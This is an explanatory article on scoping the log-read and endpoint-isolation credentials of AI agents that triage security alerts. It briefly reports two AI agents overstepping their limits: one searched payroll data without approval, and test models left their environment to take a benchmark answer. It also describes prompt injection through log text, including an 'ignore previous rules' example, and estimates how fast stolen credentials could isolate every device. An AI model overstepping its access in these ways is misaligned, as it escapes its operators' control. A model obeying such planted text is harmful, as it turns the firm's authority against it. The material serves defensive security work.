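# Least-privilege credentials for AI agents that triage security alerts and isolate endpoints

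## What the agent does and what its credentials are

Least-privilege credentials let an AI security agent do only what its work requires. These agents work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. Much of that work is triage, which means deciding whether an alert shows a real attack and how urgent it is. Companies now hand part of it to programs in which a large language model chooses the queries to run and the actions to take. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a summary of a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, half of organisations have agents that do security or monitoring work.

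Such an agent depends on two systems. The SIEM (security information and event management) collects an organisation's logs and raises alerts from them. EDR (endpoint detection and response) is software on each laptop, server or other endpoint that reports activity there and carries out response commands. One of those commands, isolation, which some vendors call containment, cuts the device off the network except for its link to the EDR service. An analyst normally releases the device over that link, but the link can fail. Microsoft warns that a device behind a full VPN tunnel can't reach Microsoft's EDR service once isolation begins.

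Patel (2025) explains in *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* that the "AI analyst" security teams see as a chat window consists of a language model, a set of tools, and one or more service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people. The model uses the tools to send requests to the SIEM, the EDR and the ticketing system. These requests go through APIs, the interfaces that let one program call another, and each API checks a credential before it responds.

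### One alert, from the log to the isolated laptop

The firm in this example and its numbers are invented. It has 6,000 endpoints, 150 of which are on its critical device list. Isolating a device on this list would stop the business or its defence against attacks. The list includes the domain controllers that check every Windows login. The SIEM raises 2,000 alerts a day. The agent makes ten API calls for each alert, or 20,000 a day, and about 12 of those calls (about one in 1,700) isolate a device. The example uses Microsoft's security products only because Microsoft publishes the name of the permission each API request requires.

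Suppose the SIEM raises an alert because a laptop in the accounts department ran an encoded command and then contacted an unfamiliar address. The agent first has to read the alert and claim it. Microsoft sells a Security Alert Triage Agent that does this. Its triage of phishing reports is generally available, and its triage of some cloud and identity alerts is in preview. The agent starts when a relevant alert appears and assigns the alert to itself. For cloud and identity alerts, it needs three permissions: read access to Security Copilot (Microsoft's AI security service), read access to basic security data, and "Alerts (manage)", which lets it change alerts as well as read them.

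The agent then searches the firm's logs to find out who was logged in to the laptop, what else ran on it and whether other devices contacted the same address. The permission for these searches is ThreatHunting.Read.All, the narrowest that Microsoft lists for the request. An agent from a year or two ago may hold other permissions, such as AdvancedHunting.Read.All, for older interfaces that Microsoft says will stop returning data on 1 February 2027. Firms with such agents will have to grant new permissions and could review the old ones at the same time.

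The model then turns the search results into a verdict. If the model runs at an outside provider, the agent also needs an API key for that provider, which is a fixed secret string that identifies the calling program. The agent uses its permission to manage alerts to write the verdict back. Microsoft's agent marks false alarms as false positives and closes them, but marks real threats as true positives and leaves the incidents open for an analyst. Even this permission lets the agent do some damage, because an analyst is unlikely to look again at a real attack that the agent has closed as a false alarm.

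Microsoft's triage agent stops after giving a verdict. The invented firm's agent also sends an isolation command, which requires the Machine.Isolate permission. The request includes the device, the type of isolation, a comment, and an access token (a time-limited string that proves what the program may do). In Microsoft's sample request, the comment is "Isolate machine due to alert 1234". The request has no other field for the alert, and the comment is free text for the record, so a program with a valid token could send the same command even if alert 1234 did not exist. In some products, the permission to isolate a device also covers other commands.

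### Keys, tokens and permissions

Microsoft describes five steps for obtaining and using the access token in that last request: registering the program as an application in Entra, the company's identity service; assigning permissions to it; creating a key for it; using the key to obtain a token; and sending the token with each request. The permissions make up the credential's scope, meaning the operations and data it allows.

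The token is a bearer token, so the API accepts it from anyone who presents it. A thief can use a stolen token until it expires, but can use a stolen key to keep requesting new tokens until someone replaces the key or it expires.

Permissions come in two kinds, delegated and application, and only delegated permissions hold the agent to a user's limits. A delegated permission lets a program act on behalf of a signed-in user, and Microsoft explains that the program can never access anything the user couldn't. To isolate a laptop this way, the agent needs a user who has the "Active remediation actions" role permission and access to that particular device. An application permission belongs to the program itself, with no user signed in. Microsoft recommends this kind for programs that run in the background, so it suits an agent that works through 2,000 alerts at all hours. Because no user's limits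 apply, the firm has to build every limit into what it grants the program.

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 52% of organisations gave agents workload identities (identities made for software), 43% used shared service accounts, and 31% let agents use human users' identities. The figures overlap because one organisation may do all three. When programs share an account, investigators can't tell from a log entry which one acted, and disabling the account stops all of them. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the percentages are better treated as rough estimates.

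### Least privilege and the administrator account

*The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (Saltzer, 1973), a short note on the security of an early time-sharing operating system, credits the principle of least privilege to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Two years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder gave it the form that security engineers still cite: every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, even one that nobody foresaw.

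At the invented firm, the agent's job is to read alerts, search logs, update alerts and isolate devices. It doesn't include managing users, editing detection rules or changing the agent's own permissions.

The permissions the agent needs are hard to list in advance because it picks its queries to suit each alert, and nobody can predict which data an investigation will require. A backup program makes much the same calls every night, so an engineer can watch it for a week and grant exactly those. Patel describes an agent at a large financial firm that searched HR and payroll data during a phishing investigation, in order to "gather full employee context". Nobody had approved the search, and the firm learned of it from an audit. Patel doesn't name the firm, so the story can't be checked, but it is plausible, since a vague instruction and an account with too much access would be enough to cause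 such a search.

With an administrator account, nobody has to find out which requests the agent makes, look up the permission for each and do it again when the agent gets a new tool, because every request succeeds the first time. A columnist in SC Media writes that broad privileges are easier than task-limited ones for a team trying to ship fast. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes a scenario in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access "to reduce friction" and reviews its permissions only at the start. Patel sees the same habit in security teams. A pilot gets read access to all logs and perhaps some write access "just for testing", and six months later the account is still live and daily work depends on it.

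An administrator account would give this agent powers that triage does not need. Microsoft gives deleting users and changing security settings as examples for an agent with high privileges. In the invented firm, the agent could also switch off the detection rules that produce its alerts, create accounts, widen its own permissions and isolate all 150 critical devices. Microsoft now blocks agent identities in Entra from many high-privilege roles, but the triage agent's setup wizard also accepts an existing user account, and the agent then inherits that account's permissions. Limiting those permissions depends on customers following Microsoft's advice to use a dedicated account with minimum permissions.

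Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* covers a poll of over 200 US infrastructure security leaders by Teleport, a security vendor. Seventy per cent said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get. Organisations with over-privileged AI had an incident rate of 76%, against 17% for those with least-privilege controls. Too much access plausibly leads to more incidents, but these figures may overstate the effect. A company careful enough to narrow its agents' permissions is probably careful about much else, and a company that has just had an incident is more likely to have noticed that its agents had too much access.

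Respondents may not know how much access their agents have. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders by Enterprise Management Associates and Cequence Security. In that survey, 94% were confident that their agents did not have excessive access, but only 33% gave them least-privilege access. Their confidence is hard to reconcile with Teleport's poll, in which 70% said that their AI had more access than a person would. The samples and questions differ, but both polls measure what managers believe about permissions, and the Enterprise Management Associates survey suggests that those beliefs are unreliable.

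### A stolen credential and a hijacked agent

An attacker can turn the agent's authority against the firm in two ways, and a defence against one may do nothing about the other.

The attacker may steal the credential and use it elsewhere. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that this happens when organisations leave keys and tokens unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. The thief's requests don't pass through the agent, so the instructions in its prompt, the model's training to refuse harmful requests and any checks in the agent's code can't stop them. Only the credential's scope and any limits the API enforces still apply. Microsoft caps isolation requests at 100 a minute and 1,500 an hour, while the agent needs 12 a day. At the capped rate, a thief with Machine.Isolate could send commands for all 150 critical devices within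 two minutes and for all 6,000 endpoints in under four hours.

An attacker can also hijack the agent without stealing its credential, using prompt injection, which means placing text in data that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. A triage agent can't easily avoid such text because attackers write much of what it has to read, including email bodies, file names and the commands they run. Patel gives the example of an instruction in a log entry to ignore previous rules and export every user credential the model can see. If the injection works, the agent sends the attacker's request with its own valid token from its usual server. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that uses its authority for someone who lacks it. The agencies point out that the resulting audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. The attack works only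 if the request fits one of the agent's tools and the model complies, and experiments with injected logs show that it may not comply every time.

Several familiar defences work only against credential theft. A firm can rotate its keys (replace them on a schedule or after an event), shorten the life of its tokens, or use sender-constrained tokens, which work only for the holder of a particular private key. None of these hinders a hijacked agent, which still receives each new key. A rule against isolating critical devices can work against both threats, but only if something outside the agent enforces it. If the rule is in the agent's prompt instead, a thief who uses the credentials without the agent never encounters it, and a successful injection may override it. Narrow scope helps against both threats because neither a thief nor a hijacked agent can use a permission the firm never granted.

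An agent can also overstep with no attacker involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in a notice of 24 July, described a test in which OpenAI's models left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to obtain the solution to a benchmark. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in deployment, so the test is weak evidence of how often a triage agent would do something similar. An agent that oversteps with a valid credential needs much the same credential limits as a hijacked one.

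### Four arrangements

The six agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Reading a firm's security logs and cutting off its computers don't fit that description very well. Vendors are more ambitious. Elastic's *Why 2026 is the Year to Upgrade to an Agentic AI SOC* promotes agents that move from detection to containment at machine speed. Elastic and the Australian directorate, in its July notice, both want human approval for high-impact actions, so much of the disagreement is about whether an isolation counts as high-impact. Isolating the laptop in accounts may lose someone a morning's work, while isolating a domain controller may prevent staff from logging in.

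Companies can settle the matter in four ways, which differ mainly in who or what holds the permission to isolate, and for how long:

- An agent that only recommends reads the logs and proposes an isolation, and an analyst issues the command under the analyst's own account.
- An agent with a permanent narrow role has its own identity and standing authority to isolate devices, which it holds all the time, with little else beyond what triage needs.
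- An agent with authority that expires receives permission to isolate for one task and loses it when the task or a time limit ends.
- An agent behind a gateway never holds the isolation credential; a separate service holds it, checks each of the agent's requests against fixed rules and forwards those that pass.

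## What read access to security logs exposes and how to narrow it

All four arrangements let the agent read the firm's logs, including the one in which it only recommends. Security logs contain much of what attackers break in to find, but a team may grant read access without much thought because reading changes no device or setting.

Some of the sensitive data in security logs is there by accident. When someone types a password into the username box, the log may record it as the username for a failed login, and the successful login a few seconds later shows whose password it is. Administrators type passwords into commands, which EDR records. Web logs can contain session tokens, the strings that keep a user logged in, and anyone who copies a live one may be able to take over the session. Logs also show when and where employees worked, and a hospital's logs may include patients' details. *Protect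 PII, PHI, and other sensitive data with field filters*, from Splunk, which sells a widely used SIEM, presents redaction as a way to meet privacy rules such as the EU's GDPR.

A SIEM also holds details of the firm's defences. Many agents reach it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI programs to call outside tools. Radidiya's *Splunk MCP Server 2.0* describes tools that list every alert rule, show the search behind each one, and report whether someone has silenced it and for how much longer. Analysts use these tools to find out why a rule has stopped firing, but an attacker could use them to choose a technique that no active rule will catch. Another tool, described in Splunk's *MCP Server tools*, lists all users with their roles, and Splunk turns its platform tools on by default.

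### How a reader leaks what it reads

To leak any of this, the agent needs a way to send data out, and triage agents often have several. Suppose the agent checks unfamiliar web addresses with an outside reputation service. It chooses the text of each request, so asking about "hunter2.example.net" sends the service the word "hunter2". If the service then tries to reach that address, the owner of example.net may get the word too. On the firm's network, the agent's request looks like any other lookup. The agent might send it because an attacker planted an instruction in a log.

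Tickets can leak secrets with no attacker involved. Elastic runs three agents in sequence on alerts in its own security operations centre. The second writes a report with a field for the suspicious command line, and the third condenses that report for the case file and an analysts' Slack channel. If the command contains a password and the summary repeats it, everyone in the channel can read it, including people who aren't allowed to search the logs. If a firm's model runs at an outside provider, that provider receives every log entry the agent reads, whether or not the summary includes it.

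Elastic gives tools only to the second agent, so the first, which compares the alert with past cases, can't run a search or contact anyone. Planted text could still distort its analysis, which goes to the second agent. Elastic therefore claims too much when it says that having no tools ensures that injected content can't override the first agent's behaviour.

### What enrichment adds

Elastic's workflow also gives the agents information from outside the SIEM. It looks up the alert's email address in Workday, the HR system, to check whether the person joined in the past 90 days, will leave in the next 90, or works in a team that Elastic considers higher-risk, such as the help desk. It also fetches closed cases from the past 30 days for the same detection rule, and the rule's investigation guide, where engineers explain how to triage its alerts.

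A SIEM role can't limit what comes from Workday. The first agent's output has a field for high-risk employees that can contain the value "LEAVING SOON". The third agent receives that output when it writes the summary, so a planned departure could reach Slack before the person's colleagues know about it.

When the agents had only the alert and the logs, their verdicts agreed with the analysts' about 60% of the time. After Elastic added the context, they agreed 92% of the time. Elastic reports one figure for all the new context, so the HR data's contribution is unclear. The 92% may also be too high, because Elastic compares the AI's verdict with the reason an analyst gives for closing the case, and analysts now have a button that marks the AI correct and closes the case in one click.

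The workflow makes the Workday request, so the agents don't need a Workday credential, and someone who steals an agent's SIEM credential can't use it to browse HR records. A firm could also have the lookup return a "higher risk" flag instead of a leaving date, which would keep much of the benefit while giving the agents less HR data.

### Six layers of restriction

An administrator can limit a role to certain workspaces or indexes (the large containers that hold logs), to certain tables, rows or fields, and to a time range, and can also limit how much searching the role allows. The settings below come from Microsoft's guide to access control in Log Analytics (which stores logs for Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel), Splunk's *authorize.conf*, and Elastic's *Controlling access at the document and field level*. "None" means the documentation gives no such setting for a role.

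| Layer | Microsoft Sentinel | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace or index | Role assignment on one workspace | `srchIndexesAllowed`, `srchIndexesDisallowed` | `names` |
| Table | Condition on "Table Name" | No separate layer; `sourcetype=` in `srchFilter` comes close | No separate layer; one index for each kind of log comes close |
| Row | Condition on "Column value" | `srchFilter` | `query` |
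| Field | None | Field filters, with `fieldFilterExemption` for trusted roles | `field_security`, with `grant` and `except` |
| Time range | None | `srchTimeEarliest`, `srchTimeWin` | Fixed dates in `query`, but no rolling window |
| Query cost | None | `srchJobsQuota`, `srchDiskQuota`, `srchMaxTime` | None |

Sentinel's biggest gap is that a condition can select rows by the value in a column but can't hide any columns in the rows it returns. Conditions also compare only text, so they work poorly for dates. Row conditions need care in a security role because they can hide attacks. Microsoft's example hides the chief executive's sign-ins, so an agent with that restriction would miss an attack on one of the likeliest targets in the firm.

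Splunk covers the most layers. Both time settings are in seconds, so a `srchTimeEarliest` of 604800 limits the role to the past seven days, and a `srchTimeWin` of 86400 limits each search to one day of logs. Neither setting affects real-time searches, so the agent's role shouldn't allow them. By default, Splunk doesn't limit the time range a search can cover, and it lets a search run for up to 100 days.

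Elastic can hide both documents (its equivalent of rows) and fields. A role's query can't use "now" in a date range, so it can't limit access to the past seven days. An administrator would have to keep changing the dates or split the logs into indexes by month. Elastic also warns that a restricted user can still count how many hidden documents contain a given term, so someone who suspects that a particular password is in the logs could check.

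In all three products, a second role usually widens access. In Elastic's example, one role shows a single field of every document and another shows every field of some documents, but a user with both can read everything. Splunk applies the least restrictive time limit among a user's roles. Microsoft's *Manage table-level access in a Log Analytics workspace* warns that the standard Reader and Contributor roles override table limits and give access to all the log data. The safest course is to give the agent one role for reading logs and no overlapping roles.

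The limits also tend not to carry over when data is copied. Microsoft's conditions don't protect rows that an analytics rule, an incident or a hunting bookmark has copied from the original table, or data that the firm has exported. Splunk's *Limitations on using field filters in your environment* shows the same problem with a scheduled search that an administrator set up. The filter replaced the computer's name with a hash (a scrambled string that is always the same for a given name), but the saved results also contained the original name in another field.

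Field filters don't work on remote data that Splunk reaches through federated search, which Radidiya presents as a new ability for agents. A firm that uses both field filters and federated search should use `srchFederatedProvidersAllowed` to limit which providers a role can search, because the default allows every provider that Splunk connects to in "transparent" mode.

Microsoft has a second system for row limits in its Defender portal. An administrator tags rows as they arrive and gives each role certain tags. Microsoft says that the system can't tag logs already in storage and doesn't support tables from Defender XDR, its detection and response suite. According to a notice from Microsoft (2026), it will automatically turn on the permission model behind these tags for customers between late September and December 2026, and import their existing roles. That would be a good time to check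 what the agent's role allows.

Query limits slow down a thief who wants to copy all the logs. Splunk's MCP server may stop a search that runs for over a minute or returns more than 1,000 events, and administrators can cap calls per minute. For Sentinel, Microsoft's page on its MCP connector lists a limit of 100 calls a minute per connection.

The invented firm's agent averages about 14 calls a minute. If the firm used Splunk and set a cap of 30 calls a minute to allow for busy periods, a thief could still copy 1.8 million events an hour. A thief who only wanted entries containing the word "password" might need just one call.

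### Redaction and the command line

Triage depends heavily on the command line, which is also one of the most likely places to find a password. The alert in accounts began with an encoded command, and an agent that couldn't see the command would have little to base a judgment on. So although Splunk and Elastic can hide the whole field, doing so is a bad option.

The firm can mask secrets before it stores the logs, for example by replacing whatever follows "password=" with asterisks. This works in any SIEM and also protects the copies that end up in incidents and exports. But it hides the evidence from analysts too, and it catches only the patterns someone anticipated. It would miss a password inside the encoded command from accounts, because the word "password" isn't visible until the command is decoded. An agent that decodes the command would then write the password into its report in plain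 text.

Hashing is useful when an agent needs to recognise a value but not know what it is. For example, an agent can tell from matching hashes that the same user logged in to two laptops, without learning the user's name. Hashing doesn't suit the laptops' names, because the agent has to say which laptop to isolate.

Splunk also tells customers who run Enterprise Security, its main security product, not to use field filters in production until they have planned around the search commands that the filters block. Field filters are therefore harder to use for security teams than for most other Splunk customers.

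### Fixed queries in place of free search

A firm can also write the agent's queries in advance and leave only a few blanks for the agent to fill in. For example, a query that lists the accounts that logged in to a device in the past seven days needs only the device's name. The firm can also limit the results to three columns and 50 rows. Queries written this way supply the field and time limits that Sentinel's roles lack.

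All three vendors support this. Microsoft lets a firm turn saved Sentinel queries into tools for agents. Elastic's query tools mark each blank with a question mark and a name, and can cap the number of results. Splunk's *Beta feature* describes a tool that runs saved searches by name and rejects characters that could turn a value into a new command, such as pipes and semicolons. The page doesn't list the asterisk among those characters, so a firm should test whether entering "*" as the device name returns every device. The agent can also override a saved search's time range, so a firm using Splunk should set the time limit in the role.

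Fixed queries restrict the agent only if it can't also run searches of its own. In Elastic, an administrator would have to withhold both the tool that runs arbitrary queries and the built-in tool that turns plain-language requests into searches. Elastic says custom query tools don't need the arbitrary-query tool. The agent's role also shouldn't include the right to create tools, or the agent could save a new query as a "fixed" one.

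Someone who steals the agent's token may be able to bypass its tools and query the SIEM directly. With an ordinary token, they can run any search the role permits, even if the tools allow only fixed queries. Splunk's *Connecting to the MCP Server and settings* says that its MCP tokens don't work for direct calls to Splunk's API.

Fixed queries make unusual investigations harder. Suppose the decoded command in accounts creates a scheduled task with an odd name. An analyst would immediately search every other device for that name. An agent limited to fixed queries can do this only if someone has already written a query for task names. Otherwise it has to pass the case on or give a verdict without knowing whether the attack has spread. A library of fixed queries also reflects the attacks its writers anticipated, and attackers change their methods. Baez argues in *MCP and the Agentic SOC* for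 giving agents enough governed access to remove friction from investigations, but fixed queries reintroduce some of it.

Elastic's practice is a sensible compromise. It uses fixed queries wherever only a variable or two changes, because they are faster and cheaper, and it lets one of its three agents search freely for further evidence. A firm with more sensitive logs, or less trust in its agent, could reserve free search for analysts and add a fixed query whenever they repeat a search.

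### The read role for the invented firm

The invented firm's 2,000 daily alerts vary too much for a fixed library, so it keeps free search but limits it to five tables. In the earlier example, the agent searched with ThreatHunting.Read.All. That permission belongs to a different API from the workspace role, so the firm can't rely on the workspace's table conditions to limit it. Instead, the firm copies its device logs into the Sentinel workspace, which takes extra storage, and has the agent search there.

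| Line | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where the role applies | The security workspace only | Other workspaces hold logs that triage doesn't need |
| Allow | `Microsoft.OperationalInsights/workspaces/query/read` | Lets the agent run queries, but gives no access to data |
| Allow, with a condition | `Microsoft.OperationalInsights/workspaces/tables/data/read` | Lets the agent read data in the tables that the condition names |
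| Condition | Table Name is `SecurityAlert`, `SigninLogs`, `DeviceLogonEvents`, `DeviceProcessEvents` or `DeviceNetworkEvents` | Covers the alert, the user, the programs that ran and the addresses they contacted |
| Refuse | Standard Reader and Contributor roles | Either would cancel the condition |
| Refuse | `ThreatHunting.Read.All` | Would let the agent search outside the workspace role |
| Refuse | `Microsoft.OperationalInsights/workspaces/sharedKeys/read` | The workspace's keys are credentials in their own right |
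| Refuse | `Microsoft.Authorization/roleAssignments/write` | Would let the agent change its own role |
| Refuse | "Data (manage)" | Would let the agent change how long the firm keeps its logs |

The condition leaves out payroll and HR logs, as well as LAQueryLogs, which records the queries people run and could show an intruder what the analysts are investigating. It doesn't restrict which rows the agent can read, because an attack could involve any employee. If the firm later wants the agent to triage phishing reports, it will have to add the email tables. The agent still needs its separate permission to manage alerts in order to close them.

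The "refuse" lines are a checklist for the administrator, because Azure, the Microsoft cloud platform that enforces these roles, combines the permissions from all of an identity's roles. Leaving a permission out of this role doesn't block it if another role grants it. The firm also has to set the workspace's access mode to "Require workspace permissions". In the other mode, an agent with read permission on a server or other Azure resource can read that resource's logs regardless of the condition.

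The firm uses other measures to make up for the layers Sentinel lacks. It masks passwords before storing the device logs, and it keeps only 90 days of logs in this workspace, so the agent can't search further back. For HR data, it uses a fixed lookup like Elastic's, but this one returns only a risk flag.

Alerts contain copies of the events that triggered them, so an alert about the payroll system can bring payroll records into SecurityAlert, where the agent is allowed to read them. The engineers who write detection rules can reduce this exposure by copying fewer fields into each alert. Before the agent goes live, one of them should also query the payroll table with the agent's credential. If the query returns any rows, the agent has another role that grants access to the table, and someone needs to remove it.

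## What permission to isolate a device really grants

The invented firm's agent also needs a credential for the EDR, which it uses to isolate a device about 12 times a day. The permission behind that credential also lets the agent release devices from isolation, and it probably applies to every computer in the firm.

### Microsoft and CrowdStrike compared

The table compares Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, the EDR in the running example, with CrowdStrike Falcon, which calls isolation "containment". It draws on Microsoft's API documentation, CrowdStrike's *API Scopes* and the guide to CrowdStrike's module for Ansible, an IT automation tool. The entries on hiding devices and suppressing detections come from a command reference hosted on Mintlify, a site for software manuals.

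| | Microsoft Defender for Endpoint | CrowdStrike Falcon |
|---|---|---|
| Permission needed | `Machine.Isolate` | `Hosts: WRITE` |
| What else it allows | Releasing devices; blocking traffic to devices that don't run Defender | Releasing devices; changing tags that can decide a device's policies; hiding devices and suppressing their detections (Mintlify only) |
| Limit to a group of devices | Yes for a delegated permission; probably not for an application permission | The scope guide shows no such setting |
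| Rate limit | 100 calls a minute and 1,500 an hour | The Ansible guide mentions rate limiting but gives no figure |
| Devices per command | One | The Ansible module accepts a list |

If one CrowdStrike command can name many devices, a limit on the number of calls may do little to limit the number of devices.

The table leaves out SentinelOne, Elastic Defend and Palo Alto Cortex, and a firm that uses one of them shouldn't assume either column applies. The firm can find out most of what it needs with a test credential and two spare laptops. An engineer gives the credential only the permission to isolate, uses it to isolate one laptop, and then tries to use it to release the laptop, hide it from the console and switch off its alerts. The engineer then puts the other laptop in a group the credential shouldn't reach and tries to isolate it too. Firms with Microsoft or CrowdStrike products should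 run the same test, because both vendors' documentation has gaps.

### Releasing, hiding and suppressing

The commands for isolating and releasing a device are separate, but Microsoft lists the same permission, Machine.Isolate, for both. A firm therefore can't let an application isolate devices without also letting it release them. This is convenient when the agent has to undo a mistake, but it also helps an intruder. If an analyst isolates a laptop because an attacker is still running programs on it, and the attacker has stolen the agent's credential, the attacker can reconnect the laptop and continue. The release command requires a comment, but the attacker could copy Microsoft's sample, "Unisolate machine since it was clean and validated".

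Microsoft otherwise divides these powers quite finely. Swimlane's *Microsoft Defender*, a guide from a company that sells security automation software, lists separate permissions for isolating a device, scanning it, and stopping and quarantining files. A thief who steals a credential with only Machine.Isolate can't use it to quarantine files.

Machine.Isolate also reaches devices that don't run Defender, such as printers and routers. If a program sets the isolation type to "UnManagedDevice", the computers that run Defender block all traffic to and from the target. An analyst who tries this on a router in Microsoft's portal sees a warning that it could cause connection problems, and can then cancel. Microsoft's page for the API command doesn't mention such a warning. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* also recommends containing no more than 100 devices at a time, because containing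 more might slow down the computers that do the blocking. At the API's maximum rate, a program could pass that number in just over a minute.

CrowdStrike's API scopes for devices are limited to read and write, so a program that needs any write action gets all of them. The Ansible module needs Hosts: WRITE both to contain a device and to lift the containment. According to CrowdStrike's *Hosts*, a program with the same scope can also change a device's grouping tags. CrowdStrike warns there that changing tags may alter a device's security, because tags can determine its group and therefore which policies apply to it. An attacker could use a tag to move a laptop into a group with weaker protection.

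The command reference on Mintlify also lists hiding a device from the console and suppressing its detections. CrowdStrike's own pages confirm the powers to contain, release and tag devices, but the evidence for hiding and suppressing is weaker because it comes only from Mintlify. Still, the reference names the permission each action requires, so a firm should assume that Hosts: WRITE allows both hiding and suppressing until a test shows otherwise.

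An intruder who wants to stay hidden would value these extra powers more than isolation. Isolation is hard to miss because the user loses network access and calls the help desk. If the intruder suppresses detections on a laptop instead, the user has no reason to call, and a triage agent triggered by alerts may never look at that laptop.

### When the agent's tools look safer than its credential

CrowdStrike's *Hosts* page describes a three-tool module of its MCP server: one tool searches for devices, one fetches a device's details, and one adds or removes tags. None of them isolates a device, so someone who reviewed the agent by reading its list of tools would conclude that it can't cut anything off the network.

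But the tagging tool requires the Hosts: WRITE scope, which also allows a credential to contain devices. A hijacked agent that has only these tools could change tags but couldn't send a containment command, whereas someone who stole the credential could send one directly to CrowdStrike's API.

The search and details tools need only Hosts: READ. If the agent only triages alerts, the firm can remove the tagging tool and grant read access alone. If analysts want the agent to tag laptops for follow-up, they have to accept a credential that can also isolate them. Reviewers would see this choice if they started with the credential's scope, but not if they reviewed the tools.

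### Whether a firm can limit isolation to some devices

The hypothetical firm wants its agent to isolate ordinary laptops but none of the 150 critical devices. Defender lets administrators sort devices into groups, and Microsoft says its roles for people work with those groups. With a delegated permission, the device limits on a person's role also apply to the agent.

Microsoft's page on the isolation command gives no equivalent condition for an application permission. Microsoft's *List machines API* likewise returns only the devices a user may see when the token was obtained with that user's credentials, while the application permission has the display name "Read all machine profiles". Microsoft's instructions for setting up an application have the administrator select "Isolate machine" and create a secret, but include no step for choosing devices.

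At least one customer has looked for a way round this. In *Defender for Endpoint permission for part of Devices*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, pwahlmueller (2024) described an automated program that was supposed to flag only Windows 10 machines but had permission to flag any machine. Another user suggested having the program filter the list of devices, which would work until someone stole the credential or changed the program. The customer wanted the limit to be part of the permission, but thought this was not possible.

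None of the three Microsoft pages describes a way to limit an application to a group. A forum thread from 2024 is consistent with that, but it isn't conclusive because it concerns a different permission and Microsoft may have changed the product since. The invented firm should assume that an application with Machine.Isolate can isolate all 6,000 endpoints, including domain controllers.

The other forum user's second suggestion was to create a dedicated identity with access to one device group and have the program use it through a delegated permission. The invented firm could put its 5,850 non-critical devices in a group and give the agent a user account with access to only that group. This would protect the critical devices from both a hijacked agent and a stolen token.

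However, the arrangement creates a user account that an attacker might take over. The account needs the "Active remediation actions" role permission. *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*, a support guide from the security company Red Canary, indicates that this permission also governs other response actions on the device's page. The agent's token would allow only isolation and release, but an attacker who signed in to the portal as that user might be able to do more. Administrators would also have to keep the groups up to date, because the agent can isolate a new domain controller if it is placed in the group of ordinary devices.

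A firm shouldn't count on Defender's automation settings to stop the agent from isolating devices such as domain controllers. Administrators can exclude a device group from automated containment by setting its automation level to "no automated response". This controls Microsoft's own automated responses, but Microsoft doesn't say that it also blocks commands an application sends through the API. If the firm needs an application permission, it can enforce a list of forbidden devices in a gateway outside Defender.

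### How quickly a thief could isolate every device

Under Microsoft's rate limits, a program running at full speed uses up its hourly allowance in 15 minutes and then has to wait. If the allowance resets an hour after the first command, a thief with the invented firm's credential could proceed like this:

| Time since the first command | Isolation commands sent |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 200, enough for all 150 critical devices |
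| 15 minutes | 1,500 |
| 1 hour 15 minutes | 3,000 |
| 2 hours 15 minutes | 4,500 |
| 3 hours 15 minutes | 6,000 |

Microsoft doesn't specify how it measures the hour. If the allowance resets at the start of each clock hour, a thief who starts at 8:45 could send 1,500 commands by 9:00 and another 1,500 by 9:15, and isolate every device in the firm in two and a half hours. Microsoft also doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each application or to the whole organisation. If it applies to each application, a thief with two suitable credentials could go twice as fast.

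The limit allows 36,000 isolations a day, 3,000 times as many as the agent needs. It may well keep Microsoft's service from being overloaded, but it does little to protect a firm of this size. Even if an analyst noticed the attack after 15 minutes, which would be fast, and immediately stopped the credential from working, a quarter of the firm's devices could already be offline or about to go offline.

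Some devices might go offline much later, because Microsoft keeps trying for up to three days to isolate a device that is switched off or out of contact. A laptop that was in someone's bag during the attack on Monday could lose its connection on Wednesday morning, long after the firm had shut the thief out. Revoking the credential stops new commands, but the security team also has to deal with those still pending.

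Releases have the same limits as isolations. Even if every device responded immediately, the firm would need about 3 hours 15 minutes to release all 6,000 with one application. It would want to start with the domain controllers and the analysts' computers. An isolated computer can reach only a few destinations, so an analyst using one might not be able to open the console to release any devices. Analysts' computers therefore belong on the critical device list too.

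### What a wrong isolation does

The harm from isolating a device depends mostly on what other people and machines use it for. For a laptop like the one in accounts, Microsoft offers selective isolation, which can leave Outlook and Teams working, though only the classic versions, so the employee can still talk to the help desk. But both types of isolation need the same permission, so the agent or an attacker can choose full isolation instead.

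Most firms have several domain controllers, so if the agent isolates one, the others may take over with little trouble. If an attacker isolates all of them, staff may still be able to log in to their laptops with stored passwords, but they will struggle to reach file servers, email and anything else that checks their identity with a domain controller. Domain controllers often also run DNS, which turns the names of websites and servers into addresses, so even systems with separate logins may stop working for staff.

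Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* explains that attackers often target domain controllers, but isolating them can disrupt the business. Microsoft's automatic system therefore blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic on a compromised domain controller and lets it keep working. A program that uses the isolation command lacks this option and can choose only full isolation, selective isolation or the type for unmanaged devices. Microsoft's page for the command lists only Windows 10, Windows 11 and Linux as supporting full isolation, but its guide to response actions adds Windows Server 2012 R2 and later, so a firm should assume that the command works on its domain controllers.

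One command can also cut many servers off from the network. If a physical server uses Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several virtual machines on one computer, isolating it blocks the traffic of every virtual machine on it. Virtual domain controllers on a critical device list can still be cut off this way if the list omits the physical server they run on.

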